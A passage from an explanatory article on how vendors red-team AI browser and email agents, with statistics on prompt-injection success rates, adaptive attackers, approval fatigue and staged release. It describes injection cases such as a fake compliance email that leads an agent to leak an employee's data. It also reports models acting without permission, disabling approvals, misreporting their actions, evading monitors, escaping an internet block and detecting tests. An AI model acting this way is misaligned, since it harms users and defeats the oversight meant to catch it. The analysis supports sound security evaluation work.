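The November 2025 retest used a different attacker, the automated one that combines known techniques. Anthropic counted only the attacks each model encountered, between about 2,200 and 3,200 for each result, so the 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards means about 30 to 45 attacks worked. The extension's original safeguards cut the rate by half in the August test, but in November by only about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and by less for Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not name the model it tested in August, so the model may explain part of the difference, but the different attacks probably explain some of it too.

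By the time of Opus 4.8, that kind of test was no longer informative. The attack success rate on Anthropic's earlier automated browser test was close to zero, so the company worked with professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complex environments. The 31.5% rate comes from these new attacks. With safeguards, it fell to 0.5% of attempts, and the number of environments where at least one attack succeeded fell from 81 to 5.

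The Opus 5 card reports results for Opus 4.8 again, apparently on the same attacks, since the rates without safeguards match the earlier ones to the last decimal. Anthropic also tested "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. With auto mode and thinking on, only one of 1,290 attempts (0.08%) against Opus 4.8 succeeded. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

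Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for customers, puts the rate for Opus 4.8 at "less than 0.08%" and gives no denominator. One success in 1,290 is 0.078%, so the figure probably reflects the same single success. The page attributes it to testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which sounds like the automated attacker of November 2025, not the professional red-teamers, so a customer checking the number could easily read about the wrong test.

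| Published | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| 2026, Opus 4.8 card | Attacks by professional red-teamers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8, thinking on | 31.5% of attempts, 81 environments | 0.5% of attempts, 5 environments |
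| 2026, Opus 5 card | Apparently the same attacks | Opus 4.8, thinking on | 31.5% of attempts, 81 environments | 0.08% of attempts, 1 environment |
| 2026, Opus 5 card | Apparently the same attacks | Opus 5, thinking on | 3.70% of attempts, 11 environments | 0%, no environments |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable, because between one test and the next Anthropic changed some or all of the attacks, the environments, the model, the safeguards and the method of counting. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 is four times the November 2025 rate, but this doesn't mean the agent became easier to hijack, since Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect scores on the older kind of test. With safeguards, the rate falls smoothly from 11.2% to zero. This trend looks much more convincing, but any of the changes between tests could have produced part of the fall.

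Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In one such comparison, with no safeguards on either model, the number of broken environments fell sharply, from 81 with Opus 4.8 to 11 with Opus 5. The drop from 5 to 1 when auto mode replaced the earlier safeguards around Opus 4.8 is much weaker evidence, because a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in five even if the two sets of safeguards were equally good. With thinking off, the count instead rose from 0 to 1.

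Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, although Anthropic also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

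### How much a small test can establish

If a tester draws n cases at random and a share p of them succeed, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the August 2025 figures are shares of 123 cases, the 23.6% rate has a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 31%. For the 11.2% rate, the range is about 6% to 17%. The two rates differ by 12.4 points, with a margin of about 9, so the mitigations very probably helped, but the improvement might have been as small as 3 points or as large as 22.

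Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes the cases are independent. The 123 cases were variants of 29 scenarios, and an agent that follows one fake notice from the IT department will probably follow a reworded one. If all the variants of a scenario succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 29 independent results, and the margin on 23.6% would double to about 15 points.

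The formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, since it then gives a margin of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

Opus 5 with auto mode had no failures in 129 environments, so the true failure rate for environments of this kind could still be as high as about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts instead gives an upper bound of 0.23%. That figure would be right only if ten attempts in one environment were as informative as attempts in ten different ones, which they aren't. The right bound is somewhere between the two, and a cautious reader would use one near 2.3%.

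The 95% range for a single success is also wide. With one broken environment in 129, the true rate could be as high as about 4.2%. Counting the success as one attempt in 1,290 is more generous, but the true rate for Opus 4.8 could still be as high as 0.43%, about five times the "less than 0.08%" on the help page.

An older result of 0% warrants more caution. In August 2025 Anthropic also reported results on a "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title. New mitigations cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not give the size of the set, but a rate of 35.7% requires at least 14 cases (5 successes out of 14). If the set was that small, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 20%.

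All these ranges are calculated as if the test attacks were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet. Nobody can draw such a sample, because real attackers invent new methods and choose among them. The ranges therefore show only the uncertainty from the small number of test attacks, and the total uncertainty is larger.

### From one exposure to a hundred

People use an agent many times, so a small rate per attack can add up. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability p, and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is:

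1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an attack success rate of 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.8 with its earlier safeguards, there is a 39% chance that at least one attack works in a hundred exposures. At a rate of 0.08%, the chance falls to about 8%.

An exposure here means that the agent reads hostile text, not merely that it opens a page, since most pages contain no attack. A user might take years to reach a hundred exposures, or only a week if an attacker fills a shopping site's reviews with hostile text. Neither the formula nor a vendor's test can show how long it will take.

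Assuming that attempts are independent can also greatly overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported. From the 4.7% rate, the formula gives 38% within ten attempts, which is close, but 99% within a hundred, which is far too high. In the Opus 4.8 browser test, where the rate was 31.5% per attempt, the formula gives about 98% of environments broken within ten attempts, but the real figure was 62.8%.

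The reason is that an average can combine very different cases. Suppose attacks work 10% of the time in one situation and never in another. The average is 5%, and the formula predicts that a hundred attempts in each will break 99% of situations. In fact they will almost certainly break the first and never the second, which makes 50%. Anthropic's desktop test of Opus 5 came close to this extreme. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, and all the successes were in one case out of 14. Attempts worked about 7.5% of the time in that case and never in the other 13.

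Other departures from independence raise the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. When one hostile email goes to thousands of people whose agents run the same model, a wording that works on one inbox will probably work on many. The 39% is best taken as a rough warning that small rates add up, not as a forecast for any particular user.

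### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Anthropic warns in both the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), the study mentioned earlier in which adaptive attackers broke most of twelve defences. As the title suggests, a defender has to commit to a defence first, and an attacker can then try to break it for as long as it stays in use.

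In Anthropic's own testing, too, success rates rose with a stronger attacker even though the model had not become weaker. For coding tasks, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. The standard version found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic could have reported a rate of zero, but it had Gray Swan train a stronger version against several older models. With 200 attempts per case, that version broke the unprotected Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 cases. A stronger attacker also raised the rate in the browser test from near zero to 31.5%.

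Some tests fall between fixed and adaptive, because attackers adapt their attacks to one system and the same attacks are then used on another. The professional red-teamers developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran those attacks on other models. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 78.3% of environments against Opus 4.7 and 62.8% against Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may exist only because the attacks were tailored to Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

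The same reservation applies even more strongly to the zero for Opus 5. If Anthropic used the same attacks, as the matching figures suggest, they were difficult but not adapted to Opus 5, and Anthropic doesn't mention tailoring them to auto mode either. The test shows that auto mode stops strong attacks built for another model, but not what would happen if skilled people spent a week trying to get past Opus 5 and auto mode together. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, therefore went further than the evidence allowed.

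Anthropic's reasoning suggests, by contrast, that the published rates are too pessimistic. The company calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the test attacker can practise on the same situations used for scoring and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

This argument is only partly convincing for a consumer agent. Anyone can buy a subscription, build a practice mailbox and fail as often as they like without the victim noticing. The attacker can't reproduce the victim's own mail or the exact request the victim will make. That is a handicap for an attack aimed at one person, but it matters much less for a message sent to many people, because only some of them need to have asked the agent for the right kind of task.

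### Is 99% a failing grade?

When OpenAI launched Atlas, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem and described overlapping protections against it. Willison replied that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap is left. He had already called Anthropic's 11.2% attack success rate catastrophic, and said he struggled to see how releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection could be a good idea.

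Vendors argue that no single barrier has to be perfect. Anthropic's auto mode has one detector that inspects what the agent reads and a separate classifier that can block what it tries to do, so an attack must get past both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also combines several measures, including techniques for isolating untrusted text. Stuckey added rapid response, in which OpenAI watches for new attack campaigns and blocks them, and a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts.

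The numbers support Willison's main point. An attack success rate averages over attacks, but an attacker can choose one that works better than average. In the Opus 5 desktop test, someone who found the one weak case would have succeeded about 1 time in 13, compared with an average of 1 in 185. Attackers can also send a hostile email to many agents at almost no cost. If 100,000 agents read it and it works 0.08% of the time, about 80 people are harmed.

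Willison's comparison with application security is less helpful as a rule for deciding what to release. In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix a flaw so that the same attack never works again. Nobody can yet do this for a language model that has to read text from strangers, so requiring complete protection would rule out such agents in their present form. Willison more or less accepts this, and has written that he expected the whole idea of a browser extension with an agent in it to be fatally flawed. But he also praised rapid response, which shortens the time in which a new attack works, and logged-out mode, which limits what the attacker can reach. Neither makes the model harder to fool, so by his own account safety depends on more than the attack success rate.

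The weak point in the vendors' argument is the word "independently", which Anthropic uses to describe its two layers. If each layer misses 5% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the two layers miss the same attacks, the combined figure could be as high as 5%. The "mailbox hygiene" email shows how one attack could plausibly get past both. It looked like routine office mail, which would help it past a detector of suspicious text, and deleting messages looks normal for an agent asked to tidy an inbox. Testing the claim would require the miss rates for each layer alone and for both together, on attacks designed to beat both. The Opus 5 card gives only the combined result for browsers.

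Extra safeguards can help a lot in one setting and very little in another, so a vendor has to measure the benefit in each. In the browser, with thinking on, safeguards cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 about sixtyfold. On the graphical desktop, they cut it only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of cases broken within 200 attempts rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. Anthropic attributes that rise to a single lucky attempt.

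The dispute is easier to settle for a particular use than in general, because the expected harm depends on three quantities:

expected harm = number of exposures × success rate × damage per success

A 1% attack success rate may be tolerable for a logged-out agent that compares kettle prices, so the vendors' gradual reduction of risk makes sense there. Willison's standard fits an agent that can empty a bank account, because the same rate is unacceptable in that case and another layer of detection would not change that unless it were nearly perfect.

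A vendor can also offset some or all of the benefit of a lower success rate by giving the agent more access. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked its extension from financial sites, but according to the current help page, the agent now asks for permission before opening them. Anthropic still strongly advises customers against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive data. This advice is closer to Willison's position than a figure of "less than 0.08%" would suggest. Anthropic decides what rate is low enough for release, but under the terms on the same page, the user remains responsible for everything the agent does, including purchases and messages.

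## Why a feature that passed its tests can still fail in use

Even if a vendor got its attack success rate down to zero in a test nobody could fault, the result would apply only to one version of the product, running on invented accounts, against attacks somebody had already thought of. A larger test would help with some of this. But several of the ways an agent can fail after launch have little to do with the attack success rate, and one of them doesn't involve an attacker.

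### Anything the agent reads can carry an attack

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. One reason is that an attack can hide in many places. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, a browser agent reads the page as it appears, the code underneath and the responses of any tools the site offers, and an attacker can put instructions into any of these at any step of a task. Images and the labels that describe a page to screen readers can both carry instructions, so testing only visible text leaves out much of what the agent reads.

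Outside researchers keep finding new ways to attack agents. Soon after Atlas launched, researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, with Claude for Chrome among the targets. Attacks can also come from a malicious browser extension rather than a page or an email, and such an extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and other browsers (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*).

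The user's wording also affects whether an attack succeeds, which complicates testing. OpenAI published a 2025 email, reported to it by outside researchers, that posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new-employee process. A tester who tried the same email with a different request might have seen a much lower rate and stopped investigating it. Input filters usually miss such emails too, often because they lack the context that would show the claim is false.

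OpenAI responds by quickly repeating its cycle of automated attacks and retraining. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such work catches obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing dots in 100 simulated runs, each with 500 incoming emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. An attacker that rewrote a single email after each failure also failed in all 2,638 attempts. But human red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, retested selected scenarios and launched dots with some known vulnerabilities unresolved.

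OpenAI considered this acceptable because the remaining attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several surfaces. The need for permissive instructions is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI sells dots as agents "built to handle everything" and many customers will presumably give them broad instructions.

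### The product changes after the test

A test covers a particular combination of model, surrounding software, connected accounts and default settings. If the vendor later changes any of these, customers are using a system that nobody has tested in quite that form, even though its name and icon are the same.

Tests can become outdated quickly when a product's default settings change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require the user's approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting that lets the software make these decisions, with safeguards that check actions before they run. The setting began as a research preview for one plan on 24 March and reached all users on 10 July. In August it became the default on four plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Tests of Claude Code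 that assumed a person would approve each step now cover a setting that many customers no longer use.

If an agent keeps notes between tasks, hostile text that it reads on Monday can influence what it does on Thursday. Constantin lists poisoned memory among the July attacks. Testers usually reset the agent between cases to keep the results clean, which would hide this kind of attack. OpenAI's rewriting attacker, for example, always faced an agent with no memory of the earlier emails. The runs with 500 emails come closer to real use because the hostile messages accumulate.

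Developers can test again after each change, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-6 Astra, an existing model, into the new software for dots. On a hard set of workplace tasks, the model's overall rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.84%, slightly lower than its rate in Codex. If OpenAI had stopped there, it could have concluded that the new software made no difference.

OpenAI wrote new tests for an agent that keeps working. In one of them, dots received a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for going beyond the task when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information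 from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI saw no severe ones.

If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The measured rate was higher, which suggests that the risk per task grows as the history gets longer, but chance is hard to rule out without knowing the number of samples. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget also improved the result for the longer chain. An always-on agent could complete twelve tasks in a morning, and the test provides little evidence of how it would behave on its hundredth.

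Anthropic has made a related argument about chatbots. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a paper the company published in November 2026 recommends judging whole simulated conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate, because a model can refuse at first and comply several questions later.

### Approval without reading

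Many safeguards end by asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so a better measure is how often people stop a dangerous command. The developer site Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's comparison, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

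Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for auto mode, and they come from a coding tool. A terminal command is harder to read than a question about whether to send a particular email, but people who use a coding tool should be better than most at spotting a dangerous command. The fall during a session looks like fatigue, though people who run very long sessions may also be less careful to begin with. Even if consumers caught dangerous actions three times as often as these testers, they would still approve more than half of those actions.

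Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so people do seem to read when there is something worth reading. Asking once about the whole plan instead of fifty times about the steps would help with misunderstandings, but it wouldn't do much against a hijacking, because the user approves the plan before the agent has opened the hostile email.

An agent can also ask for permission and then act without waiting for a proper answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, the model had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

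Vendors have responded in different ways. OpenAI advised Atlas users to take a moment at each confirmation to verify that the action is correct, which still relies on people who are already tired of confirming actions. Newer safeguards may add to the number of checks. OpenAI has warned that its checks on GPT-6 Astra will sometimes flag legitimate activity, and that ChatGPT users may then have to review the action themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic has handed most of the decisions in Claude Code to the classifier, which avoids the problem of fatigue but missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. Google asks for confirmation only at a few serious moments, such as before a transaction. That seems the most promising use of a person's attention, provided Google has chosen the right moments.

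### When the model suspects a test

An agent may make different mistakes in a real mailbox than in a test one, because a test mailbox contains only what the testers thought to include. A real mailbox can hold years of unfinished conversations, several people with the same first name and folders the owner has forgotten. The agent may also detect that the test mailbox is fake and behave differently because of it.

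OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning shows awareness that it might be in a test. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

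The rates were far higher in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because Apollo had only three days for the work and awareness was high, it concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

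All these figures count only suspicion that the model writes down, so the true rates could be higher. They also don't show how the suspicion affects what the model does. It may behave better than usual if it believes somebody is watching, or be careless if it thinks nothing is real. The second possibility complicates AISI's exercises, in which Astra carried out simulated attacks on outside software projects that were not part of the assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, AISI's results are much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

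To check how much test awareness might explain its results, OpenAI excluded every task where either model said it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. This supports the comparison between the two models but doesn't establish how either behaves in an outside user's inbox. OpenAI warns that work inside the company differs from outside use.

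Google tries to make the test harder to recognise. Chrome's engineers found that an agent began to treat a site as a possible test if the address obviously belonged to one, or if the site seemed static and half-finished. They now let the agent go to the ordinary address of a well-known site. An isolated computer intercepts the request and returns a synthetic copy, along with a security certificate that the test browser has been set to trust. A team of AI agents builds the copies: one writes the specification, another writes the code, and others click through the result and report faults. The engineers have thousands of these simulated sites and can plant an attack in any layer of any page.

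The synthetic web also gives testers identical starting conditions for every run, which the live web can't. But someone has to describe each site and user journey before the agents can build it, so the synthetic web will lack the oddities nobody thought of. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI does, keeps more of these oddities, but the developer of a consumer product would need its customers' mail to do that.

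### Overreach without an attacker

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October, because of problems that involved no attacker. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, and it used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model also did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

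These faults reinforce each other. A user can cancel an unauthorised purchase if the agent reports it, but otherwise finds out from a bank statement.

The model would probably have passed a test set made up only of prompt injections, despite all of this. The checker in such a test looks for evidence that the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a message forwarded to the attacker's address. An agent that oversteps isn't pursuing that goal. It does what the user asked, but in a way the user never allowed. The checker therefore records that the attack failed and the agent completed the task, which is the best possible score.

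An ordinary request can lead to this kind of failure, as one of OpenAI's examples from the released GPT-6 Astra shows. A user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the changes once certain conditions were met. The model built it, and also switched on every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and put the helper on a schedule. No hostile text was involved, so a defence against injection would have had nothing to detect.

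To catch such behaviour, testers need tasks with no attacker and a clear record of what the user authorised. OpenAI has a test of this sort, set in simulated workplace applications such as email, messaging and sales. The tasks are difficult because they involve ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions on when the model must stop and ask.

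| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

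OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates don't represent daily use. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test, but without a confirmation policy it made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant workplace tests. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections, but 3% of the workplace tasks still went wrong with the policy in place. The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only slightly, and it made no real difference to how often Astra disclosed data. Presumably Astra doesn't classify the remaining disclosures as disclosures, so it doesn't ask for confirmation.

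How far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short is not public. Press accounts give no rates, though CBS News quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it "a little bit worse on a few of the evals". The decision shows that a vendor can find this problem before launch if it looks for it, and that the problem can be serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI introduced dots the next day, running on the older GPT-6 Astra.

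Companies that already use agents report similar problems. Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* cites an April survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 53% of organisations said they had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The figure is a sign that overreach is common, but it doesn't measure harm, because the answers could cover anything from a stray calendar entry to a leak.

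### Releasing in stages

Vendors know their tests miss things, so they rely mainly on gradual release. They start with few users, block the riskiest sites, watch what happens and fix problems before adding more users.

A small release is good at finding frequent failures. If 1,000 users each give an agent 20 tasks, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has an 86% chance of happening at least once. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 2% chance, so the vendor probably won't see it during the small release. When a million people each give the agent 20 tasks, the rarer failure will happen about 20 times.

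Staged release is probably better at revealing mistakes and overreach than at revealing attacks. Mistakes turn up wherever people use the agent, but an attacker has little reason to write hostile emails for a product that 1,000 people own, and far more once millions own it. A preview without attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agent can withstand them.

Some release stages are also very large. Meta limited Muse to the United States at launch, but the agent quickly reached millions of downloads and the top of Apple's app chart, according to CBS News. Releasing in one country first may simplify the legal side, but it gives the vendor little time to learn from early users before millions more join.

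A vendor can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. OpenAI now automatically monitors for misbehaviour in all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though it did much worse against a specialised monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning. Monitoring also takes time, and an agent can send an email in a few seconds. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, as Mint reports.

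So the first users to encounter a new failure are generally harmed by it before the vendor fixes it for later users. Vendors do warn these early users, and Anthropic's terms, as described earlier, make the user responsible for what its browser agent does. But a preview also exposes people who never agreed to try it, because users' mailboxes contain addresses, medical news and photographs that other people sent them.

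### Limiting the damage

If some attacks will always succeed, and staged release can't protect the first victims, the remaining option is to limit what an attacker gains by succeeding. OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work. It trains the worker, but it also caps refunds to limit how much one liar can take.

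OpenAI decides where to put the caps using source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous if an attacker can use it, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, and an agent that reads the web can't avoid having sources, so most of the protection has to go on the sinks.

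OpenAI's Safe Url works this way. It is designed to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, for example by opening a web address that contains the information. ChatGPT then either shows the user the data and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The check would catch the transmission in the restructuring email case even though the story about the compliance system had deceived the model, as long as it recognised the employee's name and address in the outgoing data.

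The check covers only the sinks on its list. In the resignation case, the agent sent a letter to the user's own chief executive. A check for data leaks would not have caught this, because no secret went to a stranger. Only a confirmation request could have stopped it. Safe Url also falls back on a confirmation request in some cases, and then depends on the user reading it.

Google limits the damage at several points, according to Cyber Security 360. Chrome confines the agent to sites relevant to the current task. A separate model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's stated goal and blocks those that don't fit. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page itself, so hostile text on the page can't influence it directly. It could also block an agent that oversteps without being prompted by hostile text, because it checks the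 action regardless of the cause. But the description may leave out details the critic needs. If the description shows only that the agent is about to send an email, and the task involves email, the critic may be unable to distinguish an out-of-office reply from a resignation.

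## What a vendor needs to disclose about the scenarios it tested

Customers can't tell whether a vendor tested its agent with stored memories, careless approvals or years of old mail unless the vendor publishes a detailed account of its tests. When OpenAI launched Atlas, Stuckey wrote that the company had "performed extensive red-teaming", in a statement that Willison quoted. That phrase could describe ten people spending a week planting hidden text in web pages, or a hundred people spending three months on email, calendars and shared files. The second campaign would give customers much better grounds for confidence, but they can't tell from the phrase which kind of testing OpenAI did.

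### Twelve items

Readers can learn little from a vendor's claim to have red-teamed an agent unless the vendor also publishes twelve things. The last column of the table gives a mistake that readers could easily make if each one were missing.

| Item | What the vendor should publish | Wrong conclusion its absence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Build and model | Product version and model name | A result for an older model applies to the agent on sale |
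| Settings | Permissions granted and safeguards switched on | Customers have the same protections as the testers |
| Content sources | Where testers planted hostile text | A test of web pages also covered email and shared files |
| Harmful goals | What the attacker tried to achieve | An agent that won't leak mail won't delete it either |
| Scenarios | How many, of what kinds, with how many test cases each | Thousands of test cases mean thousands of different situations |
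| Attacker | What the attacker knew and how many attempts it had | A low rate on the first attempt would hold against somebody persistent |
| Scoring rule | What counted as a success, and who or what judged it | An attack that scored as a failure never fooled the model |
| Results | A rate for each scenario, with and without safeguards | The risk is the same whatever the user asks for |
| Blocked tasks | Ordinary tasks that the safeguards stopped by mistake | The safer agent is as useful as before |
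| Open failures | Attacks and mistakes that the vendor knows still happen | The vendor fixed everything it found |
| Testers and dates | Who tested, when and for how long | Outsiders tested the finished product |
| Later changes | What the vendor changed after testing, and whether it tested again | The published rate describes the current product |

Whether an action counts as a failure can depend on the permission settings. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help him sell items on Facebook Marketplace, and the agent sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb first complained that it had acted without permission, but later realised he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message that included the pickup address. Testers who approved each message separately would never have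 seen this happen, and those who chose "allow always" might have seen it but scored it as an authorised action.

In another case, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse's Mac app could read all his text messages, although he thought he had refused it access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. If Aten turned syncing on by accident, a test in which the vendor's own staff choose the settings would probably miss this kind of mistake, because they know what each setting does.

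A large number of test cases can come from a small number of attacks. In OpenAI's email test of dots, the 16,600 attack emails came from 100 runs with 166 attacks each. If every run used the same 166 emails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.8% on the failure rate for attacks of that kind. If all 16,600 were different and independent, the bound would be about 0.02%. The total is the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how many distinct attacks there were and how many scenarios they came from.

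An overall rate also doesn't show which scenarios the failures came from. Anthropic's August 2025 rate of 11.2% corresponds to about 14 of its 123 test cases, which covered 29 scenarios with about four cases each on average. The agent might have failed once in each of 14 scenarios, or every time in three or four of them. Anthropic could have told users which situations to avoid if there were only a few, but if the failures were spread across half the scenarios, the only useful advice would have been to keep the agent away from anything important.

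Wrongly blocked tasks are easy to overlook because an agent's attack success rate falls when the agent does less. Suppose a safeguard wrongly stops 2% of ordinary tasks. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would have one blocked every two or three days, and might well switch to a more permissive setting, where the published attack success rate would no longer apply.

"External experts" is also too vague a description of who did the testing. For Operator, OpenAI first had its safety, security and product staff attack a model with no mitigations and told them to step in before it could do real harm. It then brought in vetted outsiders from twenty countries who were collectively fluent in two dozen languages. This description is better than most because it separates the internal round from the external one and identifies what the internal testers attacked. But readers can't tell from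 the number of countries how many hours the outsiders worked.

### Six launches

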